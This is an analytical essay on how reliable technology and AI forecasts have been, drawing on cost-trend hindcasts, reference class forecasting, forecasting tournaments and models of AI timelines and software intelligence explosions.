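Nagy and colleagues also forecast future costs. They expected electricity from home solar panels to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. Large solar plants cost about two-thirds as much, which implies a forecast of about 4 cents for them. The International Renewable Energy Agency later put the 2020 world average for new large plants at 5.7 cents, above the central forecast but well within the range. For 2030, Nagy and colleagues forecast 2 cents for home panels, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of that range is about 27 times the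 bottom, compared with four times for 2020.

### How error grows with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why the range widens so quickly. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the shock left it. A forecaster estimates the fixed amount from the last m yearly changes and extends it t years ahead. Then

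average squared error = (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (t + t² ÷ m)

measured in units of the estimated variance of the yearly shocks. The t inside the brackets comes from new shocks, which pile up over time. The t² ÷ m comes from a slightly wrong trend, which pushes the forecast further off every year. The fraction in front allows for the forecaster having judged the size of the shocks from few data. The table takes the square root, so that the error is a multiple of a typical yearly shock.

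| Years ahead | Error using 5 yearly changes | Error using 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each using only six years of data. Errors grew with the length of the forecast, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Once they allowed for this, the formula matched the record well. Beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast.

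They had collected 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement. Dropping them favors the method, since a forecaster at the time would not have known which technologies would fail to improve. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Experts also forecast it badly, underestimating American nuclear costs by a factor of about three for several decades.

Fast-improving technologies were also less steady. The cost of American milk fell about 2% a year, with typical shocks of about 2%. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half each year, and a typical shock could move it off its trend by a factor of about two. If the same relation holds for AI, whose measured abilities multiply severalfold in a year, its trends should be harder to forecast than most in the study.

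### Analogies and conflicts

Researchers have much less evidence on analogies. In the best experiment, reported in *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), Green and Armstrong asked experts to predict how eight real conflicts had ended. They disguised the conflicts, which included a pay dispute in professional sport and a confrontation between two countries over a dam, and gave the experts three to six possible outcomes for each.

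Some experts just chose an outcome. Others listed as many similar past cases as they could, rated how similar each one was, and recorded how it had ended. The researchers then used the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast. This procedure makes it harder for an expert to choose an answer first and then look for a case to support it.

Unaided experts forecasting conflicts were right 32% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing. Experts who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time, or 60% if they thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one. Discussing the conflicts with other people did not improve their accuracy.

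The gain is real but varies by conflict. In Green and Armstrong's working paper (2004), the sports dispute and the dam conflict account for about three-quarters of it. In a nurses' pay dispute, unaided experts were right 73% of the time, compared with 57% for those using analogies. The researchers also did not assign experts to the two methods at random. Even structured analogies gave the wrong answer more than half the time.

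Experts' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that when experts predicted conflicts unaided, their 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and their 35 low-confidence forecasts were right 41% of the time. With so few forecasts, the difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to trust confident forecasts more.

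### Construction budgets

The best practical test of base rates comes from construction. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who developed the idea behind it, often illustrated that idea with his experience of planning a school curriculum with colleagues. Their estimates of the time needed to finish a proposal ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked an experienced member of the team about similar projects. The colleague recalled that about 40% of such teams had given up and that the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

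Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, found the same optimism in transport. Crikey's *why do transport projects always run over cost estimates* (2013) summarises his figures for railways, which on average cost 44.7% more than planned and attracted 51.4% fewer passengers. *From Nobel Prize to project management* points out that the two errors compound when planners compare costs with benefits. If benefits are proportional to passengers, a railway with both average errors delivers about a third of the promised benefit per pound spent. Road forecasts were much less biased, with traffic 9.5% higher than expected.

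Flyvbjerg's remedy, reference class forecasting, adjusts a project's estimate using the results of finished projects of the same kind. If half of them overran by more than 20%, a planner who wants an even chance of staying within budget adds 20% to the estimate. Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003.

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 39 British transport projects approved after that date with an earlier Treasury review of 50 large public projects. The average overrun was 38% in the Treasury review and 5% in the later projects. Park also looked at 68 American projects whose planners did not use the method. Of the British transport projects, 62% finished within budget, against a target of 50%, while 53% of the American projects did, against a target of 70%.

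Some of the improvement probably has other causes. The earlier British projects were of many kinds, while 35 of the later ones were roads. Park counted only completed projects and only cost increases that came after the design was finished. Larger budgets also prevent overruns without lowering costs, and may encourage managers to spend the extra money.

After 2003, British projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. The method removed most of the average bias, but planners couldn't use it to identify which projects would go wrong. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, a case study of a single megaproject, also criticises the method's accuracy. An accurate average is useful to a government building 39 roads, but individual errors matter more when forecasting AGI, which is a single event.

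Flyvbjerg thought the method would do little where planners deliberately understated costs to win approval. Kahneman thought it would still help because it ignores the planners' own estimates, and Park's results favour his view. Their disagreement also matters for AI, where companies have a financial interest in what people expect.

### Too far and too soon

Famous forecasts have failed in both directions. Henry Adams forecast that thought would reach its limit by 2025, using a formula he worked out in a 1909 essay that was published only after his death. He assumed that history moves through phases, and that the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. If a mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, an electrical phase would last about 17 years and a final one about four, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase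 lasted a century longer, the next two would last 20 years and about four and a half, and thought would reach its limit in 2025.

Adams's forecast depends on the unit of time because it uses square roots. Counted in decades, his 300 years become 30, the next two phases last about 55 and 23 years, and thought reaches its limit in 1978 instead of 1921. The coal trend behind his law of acceleration also failed to continue. Adams thought that world output had doubled every ten years or so since 1840. At that pace, output would have grown almost 6,000-fold between 1900 and 2025, but it grew roughly twelvefold.

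Energy forecasters made the opposite mistake about solar power. Astral Codex Ten shows that the International Energy Agency, in its annual scenarios for the world's energy supply, repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to level off, but it kept growing. The agency can fairly say that its main scenarios describe what would follow from governments' existing plans, and that governments later did more. But repeated errors in the same direction suggest a problem with the agency's method, because chance would have produced some errors in the other direction.

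United Nations demographers have repeatedly expected falling birth rates to stabilise. In South Korea the rate kept falling, to about 0.7 children per woman in 2023, before recovering slightly.

### Scored forecasts about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people with proven records on short-range questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by mid-2025. Four of those 38 asked how well AI would do on particular tests. The table gives the probability that each group had put on what happened.

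| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The same rapid progress in language models lies behind all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A general bias in favour of new technology would not explain errors in both directions.

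Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that extended the current trend and one that assumed no change. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

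The institute had hoped to learn whose long-range views to trust, but it found no relation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions, which included AI test scores, and their beliefs about catastrophe by 2100.

Ajeya Cotra's 2026 forecast shows how quickly a careful extrapolation can go out of date. In January, her median for METR's time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she judged this much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's tests that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

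The January error came mostly from the choice of doubling time. At the time, the best model had a horizon of about five hours. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months, the faster pace that METR's newer data suggested, it would have reached about 50 hours in a year.

Nobody can score either figure properly, because METR's original tasks stop giving reliable measurements at about 16 hours. Ramez Naam's rough conversion from another index gave 26.7 hours at the start of September. If that is right, the January median was too low, and the March guess may turn out too high. Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would be doing all of AI research by the end of the year, and wrote in Planned Obsolescence that no solid trend ruled it out. In November METR was still describing AI as a help to researchers. If full automation doesn't happen by New Year, that will be the outcome Cotra considered more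 likely.

Long-range forecasts of AI seem to have a worse record. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 past predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts and to those in earlier predictions that had already failed. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. A forecast that can move so far in one year should have a very wide range.

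*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) includes near-term forecasts of METR's time horizon, which the institute can score fairly soon. The panel also forecast when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, so it may take decades to find out how accurate those forecasts were.

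### What carries over to AI

The evidence is strongest for short extrapolations of one quantity measured the same way for years. The price of computing and the supply of AI chips are close to the cases Nagy and colleagues tested. METR's time horizon is less similar, because it measures ability rather than cost, its record is only seven years long, and METR has had to replace its tasks. The best support for using it is that simple trends beat individual judgement in the tournament.

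*Technology Review*, MIT's magazine, attempted the harder task of predicting breakthrough technologies. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judges the magazine's forecasts poor and suggests watching for electronic components that have improved rapidly over decades.

Forecasts of social transformation need several such steps in a row. Suppose a forecaster typically gets the growth of computing power wrong by a factor of two, the AI ability that growth will produce by another factor of two, and the economic effect of that ability by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, but the final forecast will still typically be off by a factor of about four. If all three errors are in the same direction, it will be off by a factor of twelve.

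No study has scored forecasts from eras or cycles on dozens of cases, because there haven't been dozens to score. Kondratiev successfully forecast depressions and Turchin successfully forecast unrest, but each success was a single forecast. The experiment on analogies isn't a substitute, since its experts chose among a few possible endings to an ordinary dispute. They did best when they had direct experience of a similar dispute, and nobody alive has direct experience of the Industrial Revolution. The record is more thin than bad, so it justifies wide ranges but not a confident prediction that nothing will change.

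The cases people cite in arguments are also a biased sample. Alexander's post lists forecasters who expected a trend to bend too soon, including the team that fitted an S-curve to METR's data. It would be as easy to list people who extended a trend too far, such as Adams and von Foerster. The same post mentions the airspeed record, which rose from about 975 kilometres an hour in 1945 to 3,529 in 1976. At that rate of growth it would now be about 28,000, the speed of a satellite in low orbit, but the 1976 record still stands.

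Even careful databases have this problem to some degree. Nagy and colleagues used whatever technologies had suitable records, and people keep better records of products that catch on. In construction, the bias makes projects look better than they were. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, explain that well-run projects are more likely to have good data and that managers of bad ones have reasons to withhold theirs. Kahneman's curriculum story was selected in a similar way. It became famous because the pessimistic base rate was right, and a team that ignored the same warning and finished in 20 months would have had much less reason to tell anyone.

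## How much do current AI forecasts depend on these patterns?

Nobody has been able to score forecasts based on eras or cycles, so it matters how heavily today's AI forecasts rely on these patterns. Fisher and Severini think the reliance is heavy. They sort the people who argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI) into transformationalists and sceptics. Transformationalists expect AGI to change society profoundly. Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, treat this as inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, call it likely if certain conditions hold. Sceptics doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Weak sceptics, such as Modis, make long-range forecasts but get different results, while strong ones, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully make such forecasts.

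In this account, a writer's camp depends on their answers to three questions: whether something that isn't alive can be intelligent and whether we would recognise it if it were, what span of time a forecaster should consider, and whether technical progress will speed up, hold steady or stall. For Fisher and Severini, the last answer depends on whether bottlenecks, which hold up other work, multiply faster than the innovations that remove them. If they do, progress stagnates, but if innovations multiply faster, each one makes the next easier and progress keeps accelerating. They think that science cannot prove an answer to any of the three questions.

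Fisher and Severini's evidence is a close reading of selected books and papers, from Henry Adams to Daron Acemoglu. It is strongest on writers who state their view of history openly, such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has written of "Moore's Law for everything". It is weaker on those who rely on surveys. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) rejected Kurzweil's reasoning and used polls of experts instead. Fisher and Severini suspect that the same ideas influenced the polls unnoticed, because only 31% of those invited to the main poll answered and about 68% of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. These figures suggest a skewed sample but do not show where respondents got their dates. The objection applies much less to the 2023 survey with a median of 2047, which drew on thousands of researchers who had published AI papers.

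Fisher and Severini finished their paper in January 2025, two months before METR published its time-horizon trend, and many forecasts since then have started from measurements. Kwa (2026), for example, began with Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. If each line is as good and as concise as before, Kwa's economic models all imply that AI coding tools have more than doubled what a researcher there gets done. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is a large one. The calculation doesn't depend on any pattern in the history of technology, but it covers only one company, and using it to predict changes in society still requires a theory of how technology spreads.

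### What eight forecasts take from history

A forecaster can take four things from history: the definition of the event, a starting probability, a parameter (a number that the calculation needs), or an illustration that makes the forecast easier to picture. You can tell them apart by removing the history and seeing whether the forecast changes. The eight forecasts compared here are not a random sample, since each is either well known or uses a method that the others do not, and they come from both camps.

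Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses the Industrial Revolution to define transformative AI (TAI) as AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast. Output would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25, as she told Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. She chose tenfold because growth rose from roughly 0.1% a year before the Industrial Revolution to roughly 1% after it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*.

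Historians could dispute that figure. British output per worker grew only about three times as fast after 1830 as in the decades before. By that standard, the threshold would be a doubling every eight years, or growth of about 9% a year instead of 32%. But Cotra's date would hardly change, because she bases it on when somebody could afford to train a model that does a remote worker's job about as well and as cheaply, not on growth rates.

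For this she needs to know how much computation the training would take. The human brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each fires about once a second. Counting one to ten arithmetic operations per firing gives about 10^15 operations a second. Cotra's central estimate for the model is ten times higher, mainly because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's. Then

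training computation = operations per second × seconds in each training example × number of examples

An example might last a second if a model can learn a job almost word by word, or years if it has to see the results of long projects. A year has about 30 million seconds, which is the main reason her three central estimates range from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations. She combined these with three other estimates, one based on all the computation that animals' brains performed during evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

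The 2052 date now looks too late, for reasons unrelated to the Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to one parameter, the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computation a task needs. Cotra based her estimate mainly on a study of six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019, then adjusted it towards slower progress. She wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year.

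Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the roughly 3.6-fold she had expected. AI in 2020 was about 12 orders of magnitude short of her target. At a constant rate, closing that gap takes about 22 years with 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years with 10.7-fold growth. When John Crox put the measured rates into a version of the model Davidson published in 2023, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

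Erdil gets a starting probability from natural history. He reasons that evolution found the brain's learning method using at most 10^45 operations, while developers have probably spent between 10^26 and 10^30 so far. If the amount they need is equally likely to be any power of ten in between, the thousandfold increase he expects by 2030 covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers, which gives a 16 to 20% chance of reaching that amount by then. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The estimate depends mostly on the "equally likely" assumption, and evolution provides only the upper limit.

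The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, relies little on long-run history. It mainly forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The original version extended the trend in METR's time horizons. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

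Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now about 2, that the part of it above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028. He treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound on today's uplift. Starting from 1.04 would take 8.9 doublings and put the arrival in early 2030. Both calculations use the same growth rate, so the two-year gap comes from uncertainty about today's uplift.

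All three methods gave similar dates, which the team finds somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. The team also assumes that companies move as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows them down. An early date for the Automated Coder is therefore compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow diffusion, which concerns the rest of the economy.

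METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. It assumes that computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates, so its forecast depends almost entirely on recent trends. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032.

Acemoglu's sceptical estimate of 0.7% more output over ten years does not depend on long-run history either. It is the product of the share of tasks that AI could affect (20%), the share of those worth automating (23%) and the cost saving on each (15%). Erdil notes that the 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and that the 15% assumes AI saves 30% of labour costs, which are about half of total costs.

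None of the numbers in Acemoglu's calculation come from steam or electricity, but they all describe AI as it was when he wrote. The result would be 3% if all the exposed tasks were worth automating, and 25% if AI could do half of all tasks at no labour cost. Erdil thinks Acemoglu repeats a mistake from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's influential 2013 study of which jobs computers might take. They assumed that a computer could do only what a programmer had spelled out in advance, but within a decade AI was doing many tasks that nobody had spelled out. Acemoglu looked only ten years ahead because he distrusts longer forecasts, but that is plenty of time for AI to outgrow his assumptions too.

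Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, relies much more on the past in *The Coming Wave* (2023). As Fisher and Severini read him, he takes the exponential improvement of computer hardware as a sign that technology as a whole grows exponentially, will continue to do so, and will be almost impossible to control. They find him unclear about why, since he sometimes treats growth as inherent to technology and sometimes attributes it to demand, falling costs, and the incentives of inventors and chief executives. Even without the general pattern, these economic causes are good reasons to expect AI to spread, but they don't show that nothing can stop it.

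Panel forecasts are the hardest to test for dependence on historical patterns. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel expected AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals at mainly non-physical work in about 2047 to 2050, assuming it happens this century. A median date does not show how each member reached their own estimate, so nobody can remove the influence of the historical patterns and recalculate the forecast.

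*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the median superforecaster in the institute's 2022 tournament gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070. When researchers put the superforecasters' own estimates of inputs such as computing prices into Cotra's model, it gave about 35%, roughly nine times as high. The superforecasters were answering as if Cotra's model had about one chance in nine of being right and transformative AI were impossible otherwise. The comparison can't show whether the gap came from a base rate, doubts about the model or a general distrust of dramatic forecasts.

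| Forecast | Prediction | Taken from history | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052 | Definition | The date hardly moves |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Automated Coder around 2028 on the simple uplift method | Parameter: how fast research gets harder | The date moves by a year or two |
| METR, 2026 | Over 99% of AI research automated by late 2032 | Parameters from recent trends | No forecast is left |
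| Suleyman, 2023 | AI will spread and be almost impossible to control | Parameter: growth stays exponential | The causes of spread remain, but not the inevitability |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.7% more output over ten years | Nothing from before modern AI | No change |
| Expert and superforecaster panel, 2026 | Professional-level AI around 2047–50 | Probably a starting probability | Unknown |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Economic effects over decades | Parameter (the length of the delay) and illustration | The obstacles remain, but not the "decades" |
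| Davidson's priors, 2021 | 8% chance of AGI by 2036 | Starting probability | No forecast is left |

In the table, how much a forecast depends on historical patterns does not match Fisher and Severini's camps neatly. Acemoglu and Kokotajlo disagree about nearly everything, but neither's forecast depends on the Industrial Revolution. Suleyman expects upheaval, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change, but both forecasts rely on the record of earlier technologies for their boldest claims.

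### How much harder does research get?

Models of how AI might speed up its own development still borrow from economic history. They need to know how much harder each improvement is than the last, and economists first measured this in older industries. Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years is the best-known result. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) connects it to Charles Jones's equation for growth in the whole economy:

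growth rate of technology = constant × research effort ÷ technology^β

The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find. Forecasters often quote the returns to research, r = 1 ÷ β, which is the number of times technology doubles when the research effort put into it doubles.

Past data give an estimate of r. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the effort, so in this equation it equals the constant ÷ technology^β, and each doubling of technology halves it β times. If technology doubles every D years and research productivity halves every H years, then β = D ÷ H, and

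r = H ÷ D

A forecaster therefore needs the growth rate as well as the 13-year figure. If productivity across the economy grows 1.4% a year, it doubles about every 50 years, and r is 13 ÷ 50, or about 0.26. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues found that keeping density doubling every two years took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore halved roughly every ten years, which makes r about 10 ÷ 2, or 5. Ideas became harder to find at similar rates in both cases, but chips improved so much faster that each extra researcher still produced far more progress.

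The difference determines whether software progress would accelerate once AI does the research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by the research organisation Forethought, explains that this happens only if r is greater than 1. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort grows in step with technology. The growth rate is then constant × technology^(1 − β), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months and that the supply of chips stays fixed.

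| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 13 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 256 years |

With r at 0.26, ten doublings would take millions of years. A forecaster who treats AI software like the whole economy would expect progress to stall almost immediately, while one who treats it like chips would expect an explosion. Chips look like the closer comparison, because an efficiency gain in either chips or software directly increases the number of AI researchers a company can run. But choosing between these comparisons is the same reference class problem that the model was supposed to avoid.

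Kokotajlo's team has changed its own forecast in this way. The timeline model behind *AI 2027* assumed, without the team noticing, that software improvements would never get harder to find. Correcting that and lowering the estimate of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding delayed the forecast date of superhuman coding by about two years. Other changes brought the total delay to about five years. The team also revised its model of what happens after AI takes over the research. In *AI 2027*, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the median case of the December 2025 model, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last if better research judgement were the only source of progress, though the doublings still got shorter in 38% of simulations. The full model also includes gains from more chips and better coding, so its takeoff is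 faster than this ratio implies.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates r from AI itself, rather than from chips or the whole economy, by comparing how fast software has recently improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. It finds that software probably improved faster than research effort grew, which suggests that r is above 1. Data on AI fit the question better than data on corn yields or drug discovery, but they cover only a few years.

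The record is also rough. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes much of the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models, and *Estimating Idea Production* finds that existing ways of estimating the returns are either narrow in scope or inaccurate. The value of r also depends on how much researchers get in one another's way when many work at once, and a company running a million copies of an AI researcher would be far outside the record of any industry.

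An r above 1 corresponds to runaway progress in Fisher and Severini's race between innovations and bottlenecks, an r of 1 to steady progress, and an r below 1 to stagnation. They thought science could not settle which of the three to expect. For AI software, at least, researchers can try to measure r. A company could help by running experiments, such as giving similar research teams different amounts of labour and computing power.

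### Measured years and disputed centuries

Recent trends can be tested much faster than era-scale patterns. Forecasters can see within months whether a recent trend still holds, as they did with the speed-up in time horizons that *METR Time Horizons* describes, and they revise their forecasts quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the team had published its model. No event in a single quarter could prompt a similar revision to Hanson's growth eras or Roodman's hyperbola, and better estimates of the population in AD 1 will not arrive quickly.

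Even a measured trend can be unsafe to extend. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came from careful measurements over seven years, but it was the least accurate number in her model, partly because progress on an easy, well-studied task is a poor guide to progress on a hard one. Ancient population figures are much less reliable than those measurements, but her forecast did not use them.

Forecasters also cannot tell from a few years of data how long a trend will last, so they go back to history. The AI Futures Project uses Lindy's law to justify extending METR's line for "at least the next few years", but says it would not confidently extend it for thirty. The team also extrapolates revenue. In late 2025 the leading AI companies' combined revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's output, at the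 end of 2031. The team gives this calculation some weight, but notes a base rate against it, which is that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. It thinks AI may be an exception because AI could in principle do everything, which is an inside-view argument.

Forecasters also use their own past errors as a reference class. Eli Lifland, another member of the team, had guessed 2030 for superhuman coding when the earlier model gave December 2028, and he later judged his guess the better one. So when the December 2025 model gave him late 2030 for the Automated Coder, he moved his median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data. One earlier model is a very small reference class, but it does involve the same people making the same kind of forecast. Kokotajlo says he would use such a detailed model only after deciding,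 on simpler grounds, that AGI is possible and that serious experts take it seriously. That judgement works much like a starting probability, though the model includes no number for it.

Forecasts should therefore depend more on long-run history the further ahead they reach. A forecast for 2028 depends mostly on a few recent measurements. Recent trends will almost certainly have changed by 2050, so a forecaster looking that far ahead has to judge how often technologies stall, how long people take to adopt them and whether growth can speed up. Forecasts about society should also depend more on history than forecasts about AI research, because researchers have measured AI's progress on software tasks far more closely than its effect on wages or output.

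### Plans and policies

Google DeepMind already uses some of these assumptions in its safety plan. Shah and colleagues base part of the plan on economic growth models, which make it plausible that automated research will set off a runaway loop of faster progress. People would then have little time to notice new problems, so the plan allows for AI to take over more of the safety work. The plan requires only that an acceleration be plausible, which is much easier to show than that one will happen. If r turned out to be well below 1, Google DeepMind would have prepared for a problem that never came, which is a smaller mistake than failing to prepare for one that did.

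Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar attitude for governments. They compare AGI forecasts to the scenarios that defence planners prepare for without agreeing on how likely those scenarios are. They also want historians of technology and econometricians to join the field, which uses a narrow set of methods, and independent groups to test the most influential models. Historians could be especially useful in choosing which past industries to use for comparison, because a defensible change in that choice can move r from 0.26 to 5.

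None of this shows how common appeals to history are. Fisher and Severini read selected texts and did not count appeals, and the table of eight forecasts also covers selected cases, so its proportions cannot be applied to AI forecasts in general. A proper count would sample forecasts and policy documents regardless of fame and record, for each appeal, whether the conclusion would change without it. Searching for the words "Industrial Revolution" would not be enough, because a text can make the comparison without depending on it. Cotra's report compares AI to the Industrial Revolution to define a threshold, and the economists' letter of July 2026 does so to convey the scale of what may be coming, but neither relies on the comparison to work out a date.
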